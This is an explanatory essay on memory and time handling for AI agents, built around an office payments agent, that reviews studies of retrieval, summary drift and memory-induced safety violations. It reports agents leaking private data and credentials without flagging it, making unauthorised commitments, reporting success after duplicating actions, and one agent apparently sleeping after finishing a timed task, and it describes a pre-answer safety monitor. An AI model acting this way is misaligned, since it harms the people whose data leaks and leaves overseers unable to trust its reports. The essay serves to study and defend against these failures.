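The models seem not to consider time when deciding whether to call a tool. The Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, and under 4% of these reasoning traces included timestamps, while 9 to 16%, depending on the model, included ordinary time words such as "date" or "hour". The 18 models also made more tool calls in longer conversations, even when the researchers compared only samples with similar time gaps. They may be using the number of turns to estimate the age of information. If so, an agent that verified the bank details twelve days and two messages ago would tend to treat them as fresh.

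An earlier study, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), found that models can use timestamps when asked directly about time. The researchers asked six models which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, the models mostly picked the longer reply. When the researchers added timestamps showing that the shorter reply had taken longer, the two reasoning models followed the timestamps in at least 98% of cases, while the two smallest models did so in fewer than half. The office agent, however, has to consider the age of the bank details without being asked.

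Prompting the models to consider elapsed time helped only some of them. A general reminder had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples (soil that was wet five minutes ago is still wet, but after four days it should be checked again) substantially raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini and did little for most others. Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned five open models on 50 of the scenarios, rewarding the choice that people preferred, and all five improved greatly on the 26 scenarios they had not seen. *Timely Machine* (2026) similarly reports that existing models failed to take time budgets into account until they were trained to.

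TicToc first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in April 2026. The models it tested have since had several successors, so the 65% ceiling may no longer hold. The judges were students and paid online workers with nothing at stake, so even a model that agreed with them perfectly might not account for the cost of a wrong payment when judging staleness.

### Newer agents and their own running time

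*AgentTime* tests much more recent systems: Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Its 222 tasks test whether agents can predict, control and afterwards estimate how long their own work takes. They don't repeat TicToc's question, so they can't show whether these models judge staleness better than the older ones.

In the test most relevant to a journal, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long 23 finished runs had taken. The answers were almost exact when a tool reported elapsed time. They remained close with only the transcript, because transcripts are full of file dates and tool timings. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short quiz questions, and without them the factors were between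 1.4 and 2.0. The agents evidently read elapsed time off the record, so a summary that drops the times also removes their means of telling how long something took.

Controlling how long a task takes is a separate skill. Asked to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Yet when the agents had to predict how long a task would take them, even Astra was typically off by a factor of 2.9, and most forecasts from all three were too high. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds for a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, counted from that point, and answered after fifteen minutes. If the harness had stated the start time, Fable could have counted from the right moment, though it might still have overrun.

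Finishing on time is also weak evidence that an agent worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. An auditor who sees only the start and end times would count the sleep as work. Each agent attempted each task once per requested duration, so results for individual tasks are uncertain.

### Supplying elapsed time outside the prompt

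Times in the prompt are ordinary text, which a long conversation can bury and a user's message can contradict. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, instead fed the elapsed time directly into the model's internal computation. They converted the elapsed seconds τ into 31 numbers: the sine and cosine of τ at 15 timescales, and log(1 + τ). At 35 points in the model, they replaced the internal state *h* with *h* + α(γ*h* + β), where γ and β depend on those numbers and α is learned. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model by current standards, and trained additional parameters amounting to about 0.3% of the total.

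The test consisted of multiple-choice questions, such as whether to reuse a stored result that expires after a given time, and a fixed rule determined each answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| untrained model, no time given | 37% |
| untrained model, time in the prompt | 37% |
| trained model, time supplied internally | 93% |
| same model, internal time set to zero | 55% |
| same model, internal time from another question | 33% |
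| model trained on times in the prompt | 99% |

The timestamp made no difference for the untrained model, even though the prompt also contained the limit to compare it with. Training again made the difference, and it worked better when the time was given in plain text than through the internal channel. When the researchers supplied a wrong time internally, roughly nine in ten answers matched what that time implied, so a model that has learned to rely on a clock will also follow a faulty one. The trained model scored just 51% on questions about quota limits alone, which it had seen in training only in combination with other rules.

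A few lines of code answer all of these questions correctly, because the code applies the same rules that define the correct answers. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend using code rather than a model for simple expiry checks.

### What the harness should compute

A timestamp alone lets people establish more from the journal, such as how old a fact was when the agent used it. In these experiments, it helped the agent's own decisions much less unless the model had been trained to use it. The harness should therefore compare the fact's age with the allowed limit and give the model the result. On 23 March, it would count the days since the last verification, look up the limit for a payment of this size, and search the journal for later messages about the account. The model would then read: "Supplier's account last verified 11 March 2026, 12 days ago. Limit for this amount: 2 days. Verify before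 paying."

The model may still ignore that line, so the payment tool should not run until the journal contains a recent verification. The model can make the judgements that don't reduce to a rule, such as whether to check the account early because a supplier mentions a merger.

The harness also has to keep the model's information about the current time up to date. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Clock-in-Prompt Is a Correctness Boundary, Not a Log Field* (2026), recommends supplying the time at every step, since a time given only at the start goes stale during a long run. The time belongs in the newest message because providers charge less for a prompt whose opening they have already processed. tianpan.co's *When the Clock Is a Tool* (2026) explains that putting a time exact to the second in the opening instructions makes every prompt different and loses that discount.

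After a restart, the harness should compare its clock with the timestamp of the last journal entry before it computes any ages. If the clock shows an earlier time, something is wrong, and the harness should hold all payments until someone finds the cause.

These age limits should stay separate from the recency scores that many systems use to choose which entries to retrieve. If the entry with the supplier's account number drops out of the agent's context because it is old, the agent may take the number from the latest email instead.

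## Recalling and summarising past episodes

A year's journal is too long for a model to read before each payment, so the harness has to select a few episodes or give the model a summary of many. The agent tends to treat a retrieved episode as an example to follow, whether or not it turned out well. A summary can omit the amount or condition that a payment depends on.

### From stored episode to payment

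On Wednesday 22 April 2026, invoice 1188 arrives from the supplier that changed banks in March. The harness writes a query, which may be the text of the invoice or a short description of the task. An embedding model turns the query into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The harness already has an embedding for every stored episode, so it can score each one. It inserts the text of the highest-scoring episodes ahead of the invoice, using as many as fit in the space set aside for them. The model reads the episodes and the invoice together and proposes an action.

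A useful episode can be lost at any of these steps. The query may omit the supplier's name, or the harness may have room for only five episodes when the useful one ranks sixth. Some entries should therefore be in the context every time, whatever their score, such as a payment without a recorded outcome and the manager's standing instruction to refer large payments. An ordinary database lookup can find both.

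MemMachine, developed by Wang and colleagues, matches the query against single sentences. It then retrieves the messages that contain them, along with the message before each match and the two after it, because a reply such as "yes, use that one" means little on its own and hardly resembles the query. Another model reranks these groups. Retrieving neighbouring entries works poorly in a payment journal, where a payment and its outcome may be far apart. Starting from entry 4118, this rule would fetch entries 4117, 4119 and 4120 but miss the outcome recorded in 4121, which a harness that follows the links between entries would find.

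Wang and colleagues also measured how much individual design choices improved the score on LongMemEval. Tuning the number of retrieved items added 4.2 percentage points, improving the layout of the retrieved text added 2.0, and splitting messages into sentences for storage added 0.8. These figures come from the developers and concern questions about past conversations, so they may not apply to payments.

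### Recency, importance and relevance

The best-known scoring rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with a timestamped list of its observations. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this rule:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it stores the memory, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone out on a date. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the memory and the query, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The program rescales each of the three to run from 0 to 1 across all memories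 and gives each a weight of 1.

Suppose two episodes are candidates for one place in the context on 22 April. The agent paid the phone bill two hours ago, and it paid invoice 1107, from the supplier that has just written, thirty days ago on 23 March. It has retrieved neither episode since. Their recency values are 0.995² = 0.99 and 0.995⁷²⁰ = 0.03, and rescaling hardly changes these if the store goes back several months. Both payments looked routine at the time, so suppose the model rated the importance of each at 2, which rescales to 0.11. The relevance values are invented.

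| Episode | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone bill, 2 hours old | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| invoice 1107, 30 days old | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

The phone bill scores higher, although it has nothing to do with invoice 1188. With equal weights and equal importance, the older episode would need a lead of more than 0.96 in relevance, almost the entire scale, to outrank it. If the builder doubles the weight on relevance, the required lead falls to 0.48, and the older episode scores 1.94 to the phone bill's 1.50. In an accounts office that handles 200 invoices and emails a day, the older episode also competes with dozens of others from the same morning, each with a recency close to 1.

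An importance rating of 8 instead of 2 would also help, raising the older episode's score to 1.71 under the original weights. But the model rated the episode on 23 March, two days before anyone in the office knew the money had gone to the wrong account. A harness that never revises ratings will keep the payment rated as routine.

Recency counts from the last retrieval, so it also differs from age. If the agent had looked up the payment for invoice 1107 yesterday, that episode's recency today would be 0.89 and it would easily rank first. Retrieving an episode makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again, while episodes it doesn't retrieve fall in the ranking.

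With a decay factor of 0.995, the recency value halves about every six days. *Generative Agents* evaluated its town over two days of game time, so the study doesn't show whether that rate suits an office where last month's mistake matters. A builder can choose a slower decay, or leave recency out for queries about a particular supplier.

### Why the agent copies what it recalls

The model usually receives a retrieved episode as a task followed by what the agent did, and then the new task without a solution. Language models learn in training to continue the pattern of a text, so they tend to produce something like the stored solution. Developers use this deliberately when they put worked examples into a prompt, but they choose correct ones. The episode of 23 March contains a known supplier, an account verified twelve days earlier and a payment. If the harness retrieves it without the message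 of 25 March that revealed the mistake, the agent will tend to pay without checking again. The agent may also copy an unsafe action, or an episode that an attacker planted.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this imitation in three agents. The first wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, working through 2,392 tasks and retrieving four past episodes per task. The second planned a car's path for the next few seconds, with 2,000 tasks and one episode per task. The third identified attacks on a network of connected devices, with 1,200 tasks and three episodes per task. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini.

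Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call "experience-following". For code, they measured the similarity between outputs with a plagiarism detector. The correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often have similar correct solutions.

A second experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the agent's stored solutions with correct ones. Performance differed immediately, so the agent was using the solutions. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap grew during the run. In another run, the researchers added random errors to the starting examples, and performance fell quickly within 500 tasks.

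When an agent copies errors from past episodes and stores the results, errors accumulate. Suppose its error rate is *b* when the retrieved episode is correct and *b* + *c* when it is wrong. If a share *q* of stored episodes is wrong, the agent's overall error rate is *e* = *b* + *cq*. If it stores every episode, *q* approaches *e*, and the error rate settles at *b*/(1 − *c*). With *b* = 10% and *c* = 50 percentage points, that is 20%, twice the rate if all stored episodes were correct. If a filter keeps every correct episode but removes four out of five wrong ones before storage, the error rate settles at about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each wrong episode is as likely to be retrieved as each correct one.

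### Choosing which episodes to keep

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for storing new episodes, each starting from the same small set of examples. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right, with the final number of stored episodes in brackets.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing new | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
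| everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| what a language model accepts | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| what matches the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made no difference for the third. Checking episodes against the known answer gave the best result every time, although the three-point advantage for network attacks could be due to chance.

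The best policy is also the hardest to reproduce, because the researchers used the known answers in place of a careful human reviewer, and an accounts office has no such answers. A language model is a much weaker judge. For health records, the test was only whether the agent had declared the task finished. This test accepted about 1,780 new episodes, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the stored episodes must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its starting examples. For driving, the same kind of policy made the agent do worse than with the fixed examples.

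The office agent has even more reason to distrust its own judgment, because Li's agents usually reported success after duplicating an action. External evidence, such as the bank's confirmation or a reconciled supplier statement, is better.

Some of this evidence arrives after an episode has been stored. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, note that later task results can serve as quality labels for stored episodes without extra labelling. The supplier's message of 25 March is such a label for the payment two days earlier. None of the study's four policies kept a failed episode and marked it as a failure, so the study can't show whether agents learn from a labelled mistake or copy it anyway.

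The researchers also tried two rules for deleting stored episodes. The first removes an episode that few or no recent tasks have retrieved (for health records, none of the last 200). The second removes an episode after about five retrievals if the tasks that used it mostly went badly. When outcomes were judged against known answers, the second rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records, from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks, and by less than a point for driving. The first rule kept only 17% to 40% of the episodes and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

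Together, the two rules kept 248 episodes for health records instead of 1,012 and reached 42.9%. (The paper's formula deletes an episode only if it meets both conditions. But the combined store was smaller than either rule's on its own, so the experiment evidently deleted episodes that met either one.)

When a language model judged the results, deleting episodes based on their results hurt two of the three agents. Accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Even a perfect judge can blame the wrong episode. In the health-records agent, four retrieved episodes share the credit for each result. A correct episode will also look bad if it is about a hard kind of task.

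Deleting episodes that go unused also causes problems when conditions recur. Cui, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Closing the Feedback Loop* that an agent that keeps outdated lessons applies them where they no longer fit, but one that discards them has to relearn them when the old conditions return. For example, an office agent that deletes every episode unused for six months will lose its record of closing last year's accounts before it has to close this year's.

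A journal can ease this dilemma because the harness can remove the episode from the set that retrieval searches while keeping its journal entry. The agent then stops copying the episode, but an auditor can still read it and the harness can restore it before the end of the year.

### When past episodes improve results

Xiong and colleagues ran their agents mainly on a small model from 2024. They found similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task, but those models are old too. In the 2026 island experiment by Cloos and colleagues, coding assistants also did much better with accumulated notes than with blank files, though the notes preserved some mistakes.

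Stored experience seems to help most when tasks recur and depend on local details the model can't know from training, such as how a hospital arranges its database or how blocks behave on a simulated island. An accounts office has plenty of these details, including which suppliers send duplicate invoices and which portal rejects scanned forms. This pattern is inferred from a few experiments, none of which was designed to test it.

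Builders most often need to compare a growing memory with something simpler. In the health-records task, a fixed set of 100 correct examples beat the 2,411 unfiltered episodes. The equivalent for the office agent would be a page of correct example payments written by an accountant. Ding and colleagues devote a section of their 2026 survey to the finding that a baseline can beat memory.

Agents can answer questions about past conversations just as well without retrieval. Mastra keeps its log in the context at all times and never searches a store, and it scored slightly higher than MemMachine on LongMemEval.

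Such scores don't measure whether an agent gets better at its job. *Evo-Memory* (2025) distinguishes between recalling a fact from an earlier conversation and reusing a way of solving a problem, and observes that tests rarely measure such reuse. A builder can measure it by giving the same tasks, in the same order, to an agent with no stored episodes, one with a fixed set of good examples and one with the full, growing memory. If the third agent does no better than the second, the full memory isn't worth using for these tasks, though the journal may still be worth keeping for auditors.

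### What repeated summaries lose

An agent that retrieves only single episodes can miss the general conclusions they support. *Generative Agents* illustrates this with a character called Klaus. When asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus had only separate observations to draw on and named the neighbour he passed most often. To form more general memories, the program periodically takes the 100 latest memories, asks the model which questions they could answer, retrieves memories for each question and has the model write conclusions from them. With a stored conclusion about his passion for research, Klaus chose a fellow researcher.

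Summarising everything at once worked badly in the same system. When a café owner was asked what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a vague answer, while retrieved memories produced a specific one. These are single examples, but they suggest that agents need some generalisation and that its quality depends on the memories used to form it.

Problems accumulate when each summary is made from the previous one. The office agent's harness might condense the journal into weekly summaries, then combine those into monthly and later quarterly ones. The source material includes entry 212, in which the finance manager asks the agent to refer payments over 5,000 euros to her, and the entries on invoice 1042.

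| Summary | What has gone |
|---|---|
| Week: "Paid invoice 1042 (€4,800) on 3 March without referral, as it was under the finance manager's €5,000 limit." | the receiving account, the missing reply, the restart |
| Month: "In March, paid this supplier's invoices 1042 and 1107 without referral." | the amounts, the exact date, the limit |
| Quarter: "This supplier's invoices don't need referral." | the month, the invoices, any sign that a limit exists |

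Each line fairly summarises the line above it, except the last, which turns two events into a rule. When the supplier sends an invoice for 6,200 euros in July, an agent that reads only the quarterly summary pays it without asking the finance manager.

Entry 212 is still in the journal, but retrieval may miss it because the entry mentions an amount and no supplier. The agent's query about referring this supplier's invoice closely resembles the quarterly summary, which contains the same words. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary can override better evidence because it matches the query more strongly.

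The harness can avoid much of the loss by writing every summary directly from journal entries. The quarterly summary is then one step from the original entries instead of three. At the volume assumed earlier, a quarter's entries come to about 12.5 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once, but it could probably read all the entries about one supplier. Each summary should also list the entries it is based on. *Generative Agents* does this for its conclusions, but a conclusion can cite other conclusions, so a reader may have to follow several links to reach an observation.

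### Measuring drift against the journal

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this gradual distortion semantic drift. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food. After one rewrite the user "likes spicy food", after another the user loves it very spicy, and the assistant ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. Their framework, called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), includes a measure of drift:

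δ = 1 − sim(E(*M*), E(*K*))

*M* is the agent's current memory and *K* is the truth it should match. In practice, an unaltered record of the original observations is used as *K*, because nobody has the full truth. E turns *M* and *K* into embeddings, and sim is the cosine of the angle between them. The measure is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated.

The measure should detect when a memory about invoices turns into one about catering, but it is much less suited to the errors that matter in an accounts office. Changing "€4,800" to "€4,300" leaves a sentence about the same payment to the same supplier. Dropping the "not" from "Do not pay this supplier before checking its account" reverses the instruction while keeping nearly all its words. Either edit may barely move the embedding, whereas a harmless rewording such as "Verify the bank details first" may move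 it further. Lam and colleagues report no measurements of such cases, so builders should test both edits on their own embedding model before relying on δ.

Changes are also harder to detect in a larger memory. Suppose the store contains 1,000 notes on unrelated subjects and its embedding is the average of theirs. If someone replaces one note with a text on another unrelated subject, δ is only 1 − 999/1000 = 0.001. A single changed digit would affect δ too little to be noticed. Comparing each note with its own source entries avoids this dilution, but is still weak at detecting changes to digits and negations.

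Plain code is a better check for exact details. The harness can extract every amount, date and account number from a summary and confirm that each appears in the entries it cites. This would catch the changed digit, but not a limit that the summary leaves out. Conditions and prohibitions are safer as separate fields, such as "refer above: €5,000", or in the manager's own words, which the harness copies verbatim.

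To correct drift, SSGM keeps an active memory that the agent can update quickly and a log that the system only adds to. Every *N* updates, in a step called reconciliation, the system checks the active memory against the log and repairs the memory. In the example, it would check entry 212 against the rule that this supplier's invoices don't need referral, and put the limit back.

Lam and colleagues argue that periodic reconciliation limits drift. If each update adds at most ε to the drift δ, then δ can reach *T*ε after *T* updates without reconciliation, but about *N*ε with reconciliation every *N* updates. For ε = 0.01 and *N* = 20, the limit is about 0.20 however long the agent runs, plus any error the repair leaves.

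The argument assumes that the repair works, which is the difficult part. If a language model does the repairing, it can misread entry 212 as easily as the model that wrote the summary. A builder also has to be careful about what ε refers to. If it is the distance between each new version and the previous one, which is easy to measure, the limit of 0.20 would no longer hold, because distances of this kind don't simply add up. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8.1 degrees, so twenty such turns in the same direction make 162 degrees, a distance of 1.95. Real summaries are unlikely to drift in so straight a line, but they could still exceed the limit.

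SSGM also checks each update before making it and rejects anything that contradicts a protected set of core facts. If the instruction not to pay before checking the account belongs to that set, this check could catch the dropped "not" that δ may miss. It could also reject the supplier's genuine change of bank, because the new account contradicts the stored one. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a user's change of address, and leave open how a system should tell drift from a real change.

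SSGM is so far only a proposal. Lam and colleagues built no system and ran no experiments, and they offer the claim about bounded drift as a hypothesis for others to test. They suggest testing it with a language model as judge and BERTScore, which also compares texts through embeddings and may overlook the same small edits. The unaltered journal is the part builders can adopt without waiting for results, since there is nothing to reconcile against without it.

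When the harness corrects a summary, it should keep the old version. If the agent relied on the quarterly summary when it paid the 6,200 euros in July, an auditor needs to see the sentence the agent read that day.

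## Testing whether a growing record makes the agent less safe

By the end of its first year, the office agent has handled about 50,000 invoices and emails. Its record now contains more items that resemble any new invoice than it did in the first week, and more that are out of date or concern somebody else. To test whether this makes the agent less safe, a builder might count its unsafe responses each month and see whether the number rises.

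Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* why tracking violations over time isn't enough to tell whether a growing record makes an agent less safe. They ran email assistants on 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An automated judge counted violations, such as leaking private information or making a commitment without authority. The running total rose for the assistant with memory, but it also rose for one without memory. As Enron headed for collapse, more emails arrived and they dealt with more sensitive matters. The assistant with memory committed more violations than the one without, but the rise over time could have come from the change in the emails.

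Another weakness of a running total is that it can never fall. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports results on CIMemories, a privacy test in which facts about a user build up over a series of tasks. After 48 tasks, a small untreated model had leaked about 26% of the facts at least once. A model that never gets worse could produce the same figure. If each fact has a constant chance *p* of leaking in each task, the share leaked at least once after *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 26% when *p* = 0.63% and *n* = 48.

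### The frozen-memory test

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore hold the requests fixed and vary only the memory:

1. Choose a set of test requests, called probes.
2. Reset the agent and replay the first ℓ interactions of its history, so that it builds its memory in the usual way.
3. Freeze the memory. The agent can read it but not add to it, so one probe can't affect the next.
4. Run every probe.
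5. Run every probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.
6. Count the memory-induced violations.
7. Repeat from step 2 with a larger ℓ.

A violation counts as memory-induced if the response with memory is unsafe, the matched response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. Let *U*(*x*, ℓ) be 1 if this happens for probe *x* and 0 otherwise. For a probe set *T*, the rate is

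*q*(ℓ) = (1/|*T*|) · Σ *U*(*x*, ℓ)

The researchers used 40 probes and froze the memory every 200 interactions. If 12 of the 40 probes lead to memory-induced violations, *q*(ℓ) is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 45%. If only 4 do at a shorter length, the rate there is 10%, with an interval of about 4 to 23%. The intervals overlap, so the increase looks doubtful.

However, the probes are the same at both lengths, so a builder can compare them one by one using McNemar's exact test. Suppose the original 4 still fail and 8 others now fail too. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 8 going the same way would be 2 · (½)⁸, or 0.8%. If instead 11 probes have newly failed and 3 of the original 4 have recovered, the total number of failures is also 12, but the chance of a split at least this uneven is 5.7%. The builder should therefore save the result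 of every probe as well as the totals.

The rate *q*(ℓ) counts only the harm that memory adds. Without memory, an office agent would pay invoice 1042 twice. The journal prevents this, but the protocol doesn't count that benefit. A fair test also counts the probes where only the run without memory goes wrong.

### What happened to eight memory designs

The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mail and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. With the probes held fixed, *q*(ℓ) usually rose as the memory grew. On the synthetic streams, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search their whole history by meaning, and stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that keeps only the most recent items. On Enron the rates were lower, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same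 order.

To check whether the rise came from the order of the messages rather than their number, the researchers shuffled the history before building the memory, first in blocks of 50 messages and then message by message. The upward trend largely persisted after both shuffles. However, the rate for MemTree, which stores messages in a tree of summaries, fell substantially after the message-by-message shuffle, so order matters for some designs.

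Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the steepest increases to broad retrieval combined with summarising, but broad retrieval may be enough, because one of the steep designs stores every message verbatim and never summarises. The eight designs also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. Recent-only memory is safer, but by March it would no longer contain the finance manager's January instruction about payments over 5,000 euros.

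The violations in the office tests arose in three main ways. One was cross-context leakage, in which information that belongs in one conversation turns up in another. For example, when an outside creditors' committee asked about a portfolio, the assistant gave it a count of 85,088 active deals from internal correspondence. The office agent would do the same if it told one supplier about another's discount.

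Stale information caused other violations. In one case, an email thread contained a corrected postcode, but the assistant used the old one from memory. The office agent would make an equivalent mistake if it paid into the supplier's old bank account.

The remaining mechanism is summarisation combination, in which the agent merges stored items into a claim that none of them supports. One memory system had condensed two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. That figure appeared in no email, and the summary helped to create it. Summaries can also lose details, as the quarterly summary of invoices did.

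### How much of the rate is real

The researchers chose probes on which at least one design had produced a violation in a pilot run, so the rates of 0.3 to 0.5 do not measure how often these agents fail in ordinary work. A random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Language models wrote both synthetic streams, and the registrar's stream deliberately includes students who are easy to confuse, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston.

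The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, also labelled too many cases as memory-induced. A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of responses and agreed with only 81 of the judge's 161 memory-induced labels, and with only 29% of those on the registrar's mail. The judge missed no case that the reviewer found, so the reported rates are upper bounds. In the example above, perhaps 6 of the 12 violations would be real.

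Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses written without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 written with it (16.5%). They argue that these errors inflate the rate equally at every memory length and so can't create a trend. But if retrieved text causes false alarms, a larger memory that supplies closer matches might cause more of them.

The main finding doesn't depend on the judge, though. The human reviewer counted 83 unsafe responses among the 855 without memory, and 177 among those with memory. The evidence that memory causes violations is therefore stronger than the evidence for how steeply they increase.

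### Secrets that no single entry contains

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, studied leaks that a check of individual entries would miss. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory in a later session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

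The researchers built 288 synthetic cases of this kind, called MemJoin, and ran each case three times with each of six memory systems. They counted a case as a leak if at least two of the three answers stated the whole secret (the person, service, place and date). The leak rate ranged from 5.9 to 13.9% across the memory systems and was zero without any history. It was 22.9% when the model received the full history, so replacing retrieval with a long context window would have made leaks more common.

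The answers behind these figures all came from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reliably completed at most about a fifth of the tasks with any of the memory systems, so the rates may differ a good deal for a current frontier model. Tests of the office agent should include probes that cause a failure only when several entries are combined, such as a payment reference in one email and its explanation in another.

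### A warning before the model answers

A memory-induced violation requires the agent to retrieve something unsuitable, so software can check the retrieved items before the model writes a response. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that extracts the people and attributes mentioned in the request and in each retrieved item, and checks whether they match. It uses the results, along with the items' similarity scores, ages and sources, to predict whether the response will contain a memory-induced violation.

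The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar's. Its F1 scores, which combine recall *R* (the share of violations caught) and precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct), were only 0.692 and 0.573. Since F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), precision was about 0.54 for the medical stream and 0.40 for the registrar's. These values are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight designs. The monitor was also scored against the judge's labels, so some alarms counted as correct may repeat the judge's mistakes.

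Precision would be much lower in ordinary work, where violations are rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor raised a false alarm on about 36% of the safe ones. In an office that handles 200 items a day, of which 1% are violations, the monitor would catch both violations and raise about 70 false alarms. At three minutes each, checking the false alarms would take three and a half hours a day.

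Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the harness could respond to an alarm by removing the suspect items, answering without memory or sending the case for verification. If the office agent answered without memory, it could again risk paying twice, so the harness should remove only the suspect items, and never the record of an open payment or a standing instruction.

### Coding agents that follow their own notes

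Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, where the agent keeps its memory in text files. In the tests, the agent has written a note in an earlier session on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service is running, and a user later asks for the same job. If the agent follows its note without thinking, it exposes passwords or other credentials.

The researchers surrounded the note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless conversations between developers and the agent. The credentials were unique strings, and a program searched for them in the agent's reply, files and tool-call log. This check didn't need a judge, so the doubts about the office results don't apply here.

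Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, but with 20 probes that is a difference of only four cases. None of the agents flagged the unsafe behaviour, so a builder can't rely on the agent to report it.

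The researchers propose two explanations. One is attention dilution, meaning that safety instructions have less influence when there is more text around them. The other is context normalisation, meaning that the added conversations, which were full of settings and services, may make handling credentials look routine. The experiment can't separate the two, because the longer the added text was, the more talk of settings it contained. Repeating the experiment with equally long text about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would help.

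The memories were also short by the office agent's standards. At the volume assumed earlier, it takes in 20,000 tokens before mid-morning.

### Preferences in the wrong place

Comparing an agent with memory to one without can't show whether a difference in behavior comes from the content of the memory or just from the extra text. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds a third condition with neutral memories of the same length and format.

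The MEMDRIFT benchmark has 105 scenarios in which an agent calls a tool for a professional task. The memories describe the user's private life and show a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The scenario tests whether the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" when the job requires "comprehensive".

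For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that matter and measured the share that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. This share was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that showed the trait. The effect appeared in all eight models and persisted when three widely used memory systems stored and retrieved the preferences. These systems often dropped the personal context, so a remark about holidays could reach the model as a general instruction.

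MEMDRIFT is a worst case by design, because a language model revised each scenario, in up to four attempts, to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The benchmark tests stored preferences rather than episodes of the agent's own work, so it can't show whether a journal of past payments would have a similar influence.

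Drift can also occur with real tools. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as susceptible. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. One vulnerable setting controlled whether a software project was private or public.

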